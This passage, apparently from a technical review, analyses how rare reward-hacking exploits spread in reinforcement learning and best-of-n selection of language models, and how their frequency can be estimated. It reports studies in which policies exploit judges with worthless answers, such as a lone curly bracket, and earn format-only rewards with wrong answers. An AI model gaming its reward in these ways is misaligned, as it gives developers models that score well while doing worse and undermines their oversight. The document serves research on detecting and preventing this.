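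Real groups are usually too small for that. If 1 in 10,000 samples is an exploit, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 contain one, and the model learns nothing about the exploit from the other groups. While the exploit is this rare, every method in the table behaves like REINFORCE with a step up to 16 times as large. The time is again roughly proportional to 1/p.

The running example is also closer to REINFORCE than the table suggests, because its rewards are not just 0 or 1. Ordinary differences in quality already give each group a standard deviation of about 1, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, changes little in groups without the exploit. In a group of 16 where one attempt contains the exploit, that attempt scores about 4.7 points above the group's average, and the division reduces this to about 3. Davis and Recht's results do not cover such mixed rewards. They also find no reason to prefer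 any of the four functions, since with enough training and a flexible enough model, all four have the same optimum, in which every attempt earns the reward.

Slow learning therefore delays the exploit, and in a short training run a long enough delay is as good as prevention. But during training it is hard to tell that the exploit is only delayed. In the plain-gradient calculation with a bonus of 5, the exploit takes about 2,000 units of time to reach half of all attempts. After 1,000 units it appears in only 2 of every 10,000 attempts, and the explanation that omits it still has an R squared of 99.5%. The exploit's frequency stays below 1% for about 99% of the 2,000 units, then rises to 50% in the last 22.

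## Examining the highest reward scores

Slow learning does not protect against exploits when a system selects answers without training. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n attempts, so an exploit can be selected the first time it appears. In the running example, the selected attempt contains the exploit 0.6% of the time with n = 64, 9% with n = 1,000 and 57% with n = 10,000, even though the policy never changes.

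Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this selection by rank. Let u be the share of attempts that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The average true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

The factor n · u^(n−1) gives nearly all the weight to ranks close to 1. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model that scores only those answers wrongly can therefore make the selection much worse while its average accuracy hardly changes. Training with a KL penalty also gives more weight to high-scoring answers, because it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β).

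### Quantiles, expected shortfall and a precedent from banking

The simplest way to describe the top of a distribution is to give a quantile, such as the 99.9th percentile, which is the score that one attempt in 1,000 exceeds. Expected shortfall is the average of all scores beyond a quantile, such as the top 0.1%. The table gives both for the running example and for a variant in which the exploit adds 50 points instead of 5.

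| Reward | 99.9th percentile | Average of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality only | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| With an exploit that adds 5 | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| With an exploit that adds 50 | 3.12 | 8.06 |

The percentile is the same for both exploits because it depends on how many attempts score above it, not on how much higher they score. The average of the top 0.1% more than doubles from one exploit to the other.

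Bank regulators have dealt with this problem. Value at risk, long the standard measure of a bank's trading risk, is a quantile of its losses. If a bank's ten-day value at risk at the 99% level is 10 million dollars, it should lose more than that in only 1% of ten-day periods. The figure is the same whether the losses in those periods are 11 million or a billion. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), written after the financial crisis, concluded that value at risk failed to capture tail risk and had even encouraged banks to take on tail risk. The committee's international standard (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, and its revised *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* kept the change.

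*In-depth introduction*, an article on expected shortfall from the trade outlet Risk.net, reports that regulators still wanted to keep value at risk for back-testing, the comparison of a bank's forecasts with its later losses. Value at risk is a quantile, so it can be checked by counting how often losses exceed it, while checking expected shortfall requires enough extreme losses to average. An average of the highest rewards is hard to check for the same reason, since the top 0.1% of 1,000 attempts is a single attempt.

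### Estimating the shape of the tail

To say anything about scores higher than those in the sample, an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail. A common choice is a power law, in which the probability of a score above x is proportional to x^(−a). The tail index a is smaller when the tail is heavier. The Hill estimator calculates it from the k highest scores and the next one down:

1/a ≈ (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁).

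Suppose the five highest scores are 20, 10, 8, 6 and 5. With k = 4, the average logarithm is 0.68, so a is about 1.5, which indicates a very heavy tail. Adding 100 to every score raises the estimate to about 18, even though it changes none of the reward model's predictions about which answer people prefer. The Hill estimate of a reward model's scores therefore depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. It can also change a great deal with k, so researchers usually plot it for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable.

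A probability plot doesn't depend on where the scores' zero is set. It plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution at the same ranks. Normally distributed scores lie close to a straight line, while a heavier upper tail makes the points curve upwards at the right-hand end. In a sample of 10,000 attempts from the running example, the exploit would typically appear as one or two points above the line, which an analyst might dismiss as outliers.

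### When R squared has no stable value

A power law with a tail index of 2 or less has infinite variance. The variance of any sample is finite, but it keeps growing with sample size because the largest observations dominate the sum of squares. R squared compares two such sums, so it becomes unreliable as well.

Kurz-Kim and Loretan (2014), in *On the properties of the coefficient of determination in regression models*, worked out how R squared behaves for a family of infinite-variance distributions. If the explanatory variable and the unexplained part have equally heavy tails, R squared does not converge to a fixed value as the sample grows. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and values near 0 and 1 are especially likely. If the tails differ and the explanatory variable has a real effect, R squared goes to 1 when the explanatory variable has the heavier tail and to 0 when the unexplained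 part does. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an example in which the true R squared is 0 but a small sample gives 0.985.

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, so the variance of its scores can't be infinite. But in practice, estimates of a finite variance can be almost as unstable. If the exploit in the running example adds 50 points, the explanation that omits it has a true R squared of 80%. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the exploit usually doesn't occur, so the measured R squared is 100%, but a single occurrence lowers it to about 29%.

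### The argument of Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty can prevent this depends on the tail of the error X in the proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true reward.

They define a heavy tail as one that falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every t > 0,

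e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

All power laws qualify, including those with finite variance. The normal and exponential distributions do not.

Their central theorem states that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as one likes. To prove it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of all outputs that score above t until it totals c/t. Since each of these outputs is worth more than t, they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

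(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)].

As t grows, using extreme outputs less often lowers the KL divergence, but the greater initial rarity of those outputs raises it. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least 10 in this way.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Power law, P(X > t) = t^(−3) | Exponential | Normal |
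|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 | 500,000 |

With such a small KL divergence, the true reward can hardly change if its tail is light, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error. The catastrophe in the title is a policy that earns an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the base policy. The proof doesn't require X to be the gap between proxy and true reward, so the result also applies to the unexplained part of a reward if that part has a heavy tail.

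The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find them. For the power law in the second row, training would have to find outputs that the base policy produces once in a billion attempts. They think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. The policy can then earn more reward by making its exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

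### Light tails and the independence assumption

The opposite result holds if the true reward V and the error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. The average true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. To see why, suppose that V and X are both normal with the same variance. An answer with a proxy reward of 10 most likely got about 5 from each, so selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for a high true reward. If X has a heavy tail instead, a proxy reward of 10 probably comes from one huge error.

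The running example meets all these conditions. At β = 0.25, its ideal policy raises average quality by 4 standard deviations, but nearly every attempt contains the exploit. The theorem guarantees that V will grow, which is not enough if the exploit does harm that V does not measure. A light tail is therefore no evidence that a reward is free of rare exploits.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a counterexample in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of true quality. Let the true reward V be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. Only mediocre answers can then reach the most extreme scores, so selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings the average true reward back to its starting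 value of 0, even though all the distributions have light tails.

### Tests on reward models in 2024

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger model also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores on the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, partly because of one outlier.

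They also searched for high-scoring text with other researchers' method for attacking chatbots. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So the evidence in 2024 suggested that reward models had light tails and that the catastrophic case was mostly a concern for the future. But 16,000 texts would contain only one or two examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and no search could cover more than a tiny part of the space of possible texts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) has since extended the theory with guarantees that allow for heavy-tailed rewards.

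### Errors among the best answers

Later work moved from the shape of the distribution to the accuracy of the reward at its top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, assume that the true rewards of the base policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the proxy only rearranges these values, so that proxy rewards are spread evenly too. The KL divergence of the ideal policy then depends on β alone, and its average true reward is

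∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du,

where g(u) is the true reward of an answer whose proxy reward is u. An error at proxy reward u matters in proportion to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of proxy scores has 63% of the total weight and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%.

The formula also shows that a few errors in the proxy can leave the policy worse than it was before training. Suppose no reward is above 1, and the proxy gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of answers but ranks all the others correctly. Its R squared with the true reward is still 88%. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy has an average true reward of 0.81, against 0.90 with a perfect proxy, so training still appears to work. At β = 0.01, the average is 0.37, below the base policy's 0.5, while a perfect proxy would give 0.99.

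Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward has to distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones, and tested this with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and adding a criterion that separated them. In one medical case, two answers tied until the refined rubric required a mention of urgent imaging. A smaller model graded answers against the rubrics, and its grades were the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter model.

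On health questions, the model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model of the same size. Refining the rubrics raised this to 22.4% with one pair of answers from a weaker model, 26.5% with one pair from a stronger model, and 34.4% with four varied pairs from strong models. In long training runs, models trained with the original rubrics improved early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

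The accuracy of the rubrics only partly supports the explanation. On pairs of high-quality answers, they matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement and 47.9% after refinement with four varied pairs. (Ties counted as errors, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. But refinement with four less varied pairs produced rubrics that were slightly more accurate on high-quality answers, at 49.2%, even though the model trained with them was slightly worse. Since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the experiment couldn't reveal an exploit that GPT-4.1 failed to detect. Comparing excellent answers makes a reward better at recognising excellence, but it exposes an exploit only if one of the answers contains it.

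### Deciding from the scores alone

Some researchers have looked for warning signs in the scores themselves, which would avoid the need to judge the answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the tail separately for each prompt. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and apply a version of the Hill estimator to the distance from the maximum:

κ = (1/k) · Σ log[(1 − rₖ₊₁) / (1 − rᵢ)].

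A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, although the rewards are bounded and so cannot be heavy-tailed by the definition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When κ is small, their method chooses among the answers with weights close to e^(r/λ), which correspond to a KL penalty. When κ is large, the weights are close to 1 + r/λ, which correspond to a chi-squared penalty. With λ = 0.1, the exponential weights make an answer that scores 1 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, while the linear weights make it only 1.8 times as likely.

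On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, ordinary best-of-n typically improved at first and then became less accurate as n rose towards 1,024. The purely cautious method stopped improving early, and the adaptive one mostly avoided both problems. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be misleading when scores cluster in several groups. An exploit affects κ only if it appears in the sample. One that scores 0.99 where the other leading answers score about 0.5 adds roughly 0.12 to κ when k = 32, which makes the choice somewhat more cautious.

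Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Correct answers usually have the higher mean, but if incorrect answers vary more, their maximum rises faster and eventually overtakes. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover:

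n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

The table applies the formula to a difference in means of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers.

| Standard deviation of incorrect answers | How often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 72.9% | about 260 |
| 1.2 | 73.9% | about 270,000 |
| 1.1 | 74.9% | about 5 × 10²¹ |

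An ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish these three reward models, but the first becomes harmful within a practical number of samples and the last never will. The formula is approximate, and small errors in the estimated standard deviations change its result greatly.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the conditions for a crossover are common. Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher one as the correct answers. It improved accuracy where more sampling was harmful. It probably wouldn't detect an exploit in 1 of 10,000 answers, because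 that is far too few to affect the fit.

### Checking the top scores against outcomes

Gui and colleagues point out a basic limit of methods that look only at scores. Best-of-n depends on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves its choices unchanged. If normal scores s become e^s, the new scores have a heavy tail by Kwa's definition, but best-of-n still returns exactly the same answers. The shape of the scores alone therefore cannot determine whether best-of-n is safe. (It matters much more for training with a KL penalty, where the size of each reward counts.)

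V(n) depends instead on Q(u), the true quality of answers at each rank. If Q never falls as u rises, more sampling cannot hurt. Gui and colleagues derive how Q behaves at the highest ranks when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, the highest-scoring answers are eventually the best ones. With errors that have exponential tails, the benefit levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring answers are eventually no better than average. If the errors are normal but largest for the worst answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, which agrees with Kwa's counterexample and Yano's crossover.

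Estimating Q requires knowing which answers are correct. Gui and colleagues used a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and short programming problems. They tested 13 reward models on these five tasks, comparing the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them involving programming.

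One of the failures was a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, from the same family as the larger one in Kwa's tests. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, reduced the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had found that their Starling model's scores on ordinary text were approximately normal, so light tails in one setting are poor evidence that selection is safe in another.

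The audit also supports the case against worrying about tails. The researchers used half of the data to predict where a limit on n would help in the other half. Their measure of the top scores had an AUC of 0.983, but ordinary accuracy at ranking answers did almost as well, at 0.972. The spread of the highest scores, which ignores correctness, did worse than guessing, at 0.355. A standard accuracy test may therefore be enough for auditing failures that already show up among 32 answers.

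This audit can miss rarer failures. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of the top fraction δ of answers changes V(n) by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. For the top 1 in 10,000 answers and n = 32, the change is at most 0.3% of the range, which is too small for this audit to detect. They therefore advise against extrapolating to any n larger than the number of answers tested.

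### Capping the reward

One obvious remedy for extreme scores is to limit the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no output can score high enough to raise the average reward much if it is produced very rarely. Many rewards are already bounded, including pass-or-fail checks and marks out of 10. But a bounded reward can still encourage a rare exploit if the exploit reliably earns the maximum score.

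In the running example, the effect of a cap depends on how often honest attempts reach it. The table shows how often the ideal policy uses the exploit under different caps.

| Cap on the reward | Honest attempts that reach it before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | KL penalty close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% | 99.998% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 17% | 92% | 99.4% |
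| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.8% |

Capping the reward at 3 is quite effective, because an excellent honest attempt then earns as much as the exploit, and honest attempts are far more common. However, the policy gains nothing from improving an attempt beyond a score of 3. Capping the reward at 5 only delays the problem, since honest attempts almost never score that high.

The same reasoning applies to a pass-or-fail check. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the exploit's share of passing answers is the same as before training. Suppose the base policy uses an exploit in 1 of 10,000 attempts. The exploit makes up 0.02% of the passes if the policy solves the problem honestly half the time, but 91% if it does so only once in 100,000 attempts. Developers who keep only problems of medium difficulty, usually to make learning efficient, therefore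 also get some protection from exploits.

That protection disappears if the check omits what matters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and earned reward only for using the right format. During training, its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Perfect formatting is a natural maximum for such a reward, but a model can reach it with wrong answers.

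Capping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its gains and losses were capped, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Capping does less harm when extreme rewards are just errors.

Capping the reward also makes an explanation of it look better. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* criticises a regression of income on IQ because trimming the extreme incomes created the illusion of a high R squared. If the exploit in the running example adds 50 points, capping the reward at 5 raises the R squared of the explanation that omits the exploit from 80% to about 99.8%. The higher figure is correct if training uses the capped reward, but if the analyst caps the scores only to make the regression more stable, the figure describes a reward that the policy will never receive.

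## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

How well a cap or a penalty works against an exploit depends on how often the base policy uses that exploit. The running example assumes a frequency of 1 in 10,000. A developer would have to measure the frequency, and at that rate a test of a few thousand attempts will usually contain no instance of the exploit.

### What a clean sample rules out

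If an exploit's true frequency is p, a sample of n attempts contains no example with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. For example, 100 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

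An evaluation of 3,000 attempts with no exploits therefore gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the exploit rate. At that rate, a training run of 10 million attempts would contain 10,000 exploits, even if training never made them more common. In the running example, the evaluation has a 74% chance of containing no exploits, and the training run would contain about 1,000.

| Clean attempts in the evaluation | 95% upper bound | Exploits in a run of 10 million at that bound |
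|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The evaluation has to be three times as long as the training run to lower the bound to one expected exploit. The rule also assumes that the evaluation uses the same mix of prompts as training and that the checker detects every exploit. If the checker detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

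### Frequency before training and frequency after release

An exploit's frequency in the base policy affects whether training finds it, while its frequency in the released model determines how much harm it does. The two can differ greatly. In the running example with β = 0.5, the frequency is 1 in 10,000 in the base policy and 69% in the released model.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much a behaviour's frequency before training matters. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge and no KL penalty. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the policy produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. The policy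 exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the kind that the policy produced most often before training came first in only 2.

The researchers had to plant the worthless answers in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data to get these results. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds, or about 1 in 9,200, which is close to the frequency in the running example. One training run without planting contained 5 such answers among 76,800 attempts, and no exploit took hold. In the runs where an exploit did take hold, it had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. At 1 in 9,200, a run of 10 million attempts would contain about 1,100 worthless answers. The absence of an exploit in a short run is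 therefore weak evidence that a long run would have none, even though the 1,100 answers would be spread over 14 kinds, the judge would reject some, and the number of rewards needed will differ in other settings.

An exploit's starting frequency does not determine when it takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded more than 19.3 million attempts at coding problems across 325 training runs, and noted when exploits first made up half of the attempts. A policy that exploited more often at the start could take longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing. This is compatible with the result from Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within the same run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. An estimate of frequency can help to rank known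 exploits, but it can't by itself give a safe number of training steps.

After release, the expected number of failures is the model's failure rate multiplied by the number of times it is used. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. A released model may also become the base policy for the next training run, in which case its rare behaviours matter in training as well as in use.

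### Estimating without finding an example

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in a setting where they could check their estimates. They took transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often random inputs of different types made the model choose a particular next token. They found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model. They picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

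Some of the methods search for inputs that make the model produce the token, then correct the estimate for the search. Another method avoids the search by recording the model's final activations on ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

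The search methods did better in these tests, but Wu and Hilton describe a case where any search would fail. Nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash produce a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that don't need to find an example of the rare output.

Later work weakened the case for search. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest tokens, the search methods often found nothing and gave an estimate of exactly zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results using the true frequencies, partly to deal with the zeros, but an auditor would not have those frequencies.

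The ranking of methods also depends on how much each kind of error costs. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true frequency p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets only 1.4. Under this score, the recombination method beat a new method by Parulekar and Liu that was usually more accurate when both errors were penalized equally. Penalizing underestimates more seems right for exploits, because an overestimate wastes an auditor's time, but an estimate of zero makes an unsafe system look safe.

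### Importance sampling from a modified model

Importance sampling draws attempts from a modified model that misbehaves more often, and then corrects for the modification. Let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, let q(y) be the modified model's, and let h(y) be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the modified model,

estimated frequency = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

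Suppose a modified policy uses the exploit in half of its attempts, and is exactly 5,000 times as likely as the base policy to produce each attempt that contains it. Each exploit then gets a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 attempts would contain about 250 exploits and give an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the base policy's exploit rate, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that figure. Sampling directly from the base policy would take about 5 million attempts to be as precise.

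The weights of real answers vary much more. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the original model is 10% less likely than the modified one to choose each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is about 1 in 1.4 billion. A few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by keeping the modified models close to the originals. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify which answers were harmful. Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate frequencies of around 1 in 10,000. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example.

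Their plain samples also show that a single answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

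The estimate is correct on average only if the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Even then, most individual estimates may be too low. If an exploit takes two equally common forms and the modified model almost never produces the second, most estimates will be about half the true frequency. In the rare sample that includes the second form, that answer's very large weight will push the estimate far too high.

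The comparison with plain sampling can't detect such errors for the rarest behaviour. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, since they had nothing to compare the estimate with. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible plain sample to confirm.

Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of most of the requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. To learn how often an exploit will occur in training, a developer would have to average the estimates over the training prompts. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors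 often don't have.

### Extrapolating from the most susceptible prompts

An exploit that is rare on average may be concentrated in a few prompts. One that appears in 1 of 10,000 attempts overall might appear in a tenth of the attempts at one prompt in 1,000, and never at the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a given behaviour.

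For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that an answer shows the behaviour, and convert it into a score s = −log(−log p). The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for the highest scores,

log(share of prompts that score above s) ≈ as + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and a straight line implies that it falls to two-thirds of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

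The tests of the method used Claude models and 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

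The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Jones and colleagues warn that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the sample.

The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. It forecasts how the same model will respond to more prompts, not how it will respond after more training. For a base policy, it could suggest that some prompt in a large training set will bring out a known exploit often enough for training to reinforce it, even if no prompt in a small sample does.

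### Reaching a rare event in steps

Importance sampling needs the model's weights, but forecasting can work from answers alone. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, using 100 or more answers to each prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also uses only the answers, and needs just one to each prompt. It studies two failures that waste computing power, far too long answers and repetitive ones. It estimates the small probability of a severe failure as a product of larger probabilities.

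For overlong answers, they begin with 1,000 random prompts and find the length that a tenth of the answers exceed. They make random changes to the prompts behind those 100 answers and keep a change only if the new answer is still above that length. Once they have 1,000 prompts of this kind, they find the length that a tenth of the new answers exceed, and so on until the target length is within reach. Then

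estimated frequency = 0.1^(number of intermediate thresholds) · (share of the last set that reaches the target).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, estimating how often answers reached 20,000 tokens required intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one example. The advantage should grow quickly for rarer events, because each extra threshold takes only 900 more answers and reaches behaviour ten times as rare. By that arithmetic, estimating a frequency of 1 in 10 million would take about 6,400 answers. However, Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against plain sampling in only four cases. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling each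 time, and they claim accuracy only for the range of frequencies that those cases covered.

The method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Answer length works because a 2,000-token answer is partway to a 20,000-token one. Printing a fake verdict for the judge is all-or-nothing, so every program that doesn't do it would get the same score, and the thresholds couldn't pick out the programs closer to doing it. An analyst would have to measure some partial sign of the exploit instead.

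The results also depend on the random prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens that Eshra and colleagues generate with the help of a second language model. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the frequency of overlong answers was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the failures happen in use. They also had the open models always choose the most likely next token. Reinforcement learning acts on random differences between answers to the same prompt, and this setting leaves those differences out.

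### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has instead made plain sampling larger and more realistic. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it took recent conversations with an existing model, removed the model's last reply and had a new model write another. Other models then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow such use of their data, and removed identifying details first.

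OpenAI can compare each forecast with what happened after the new model's release. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of 10 or more. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that later occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. They trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, so a larger sample would repeat them. The forecast beat assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. For the nine behaviours that changed less, assuming no change was usually better.

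OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that frequency, a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be missing from a sample of a million about 90% of the time. For such failures, OpenAI recommends adversarial testing and other targeted methods. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is another use of importance sampling.

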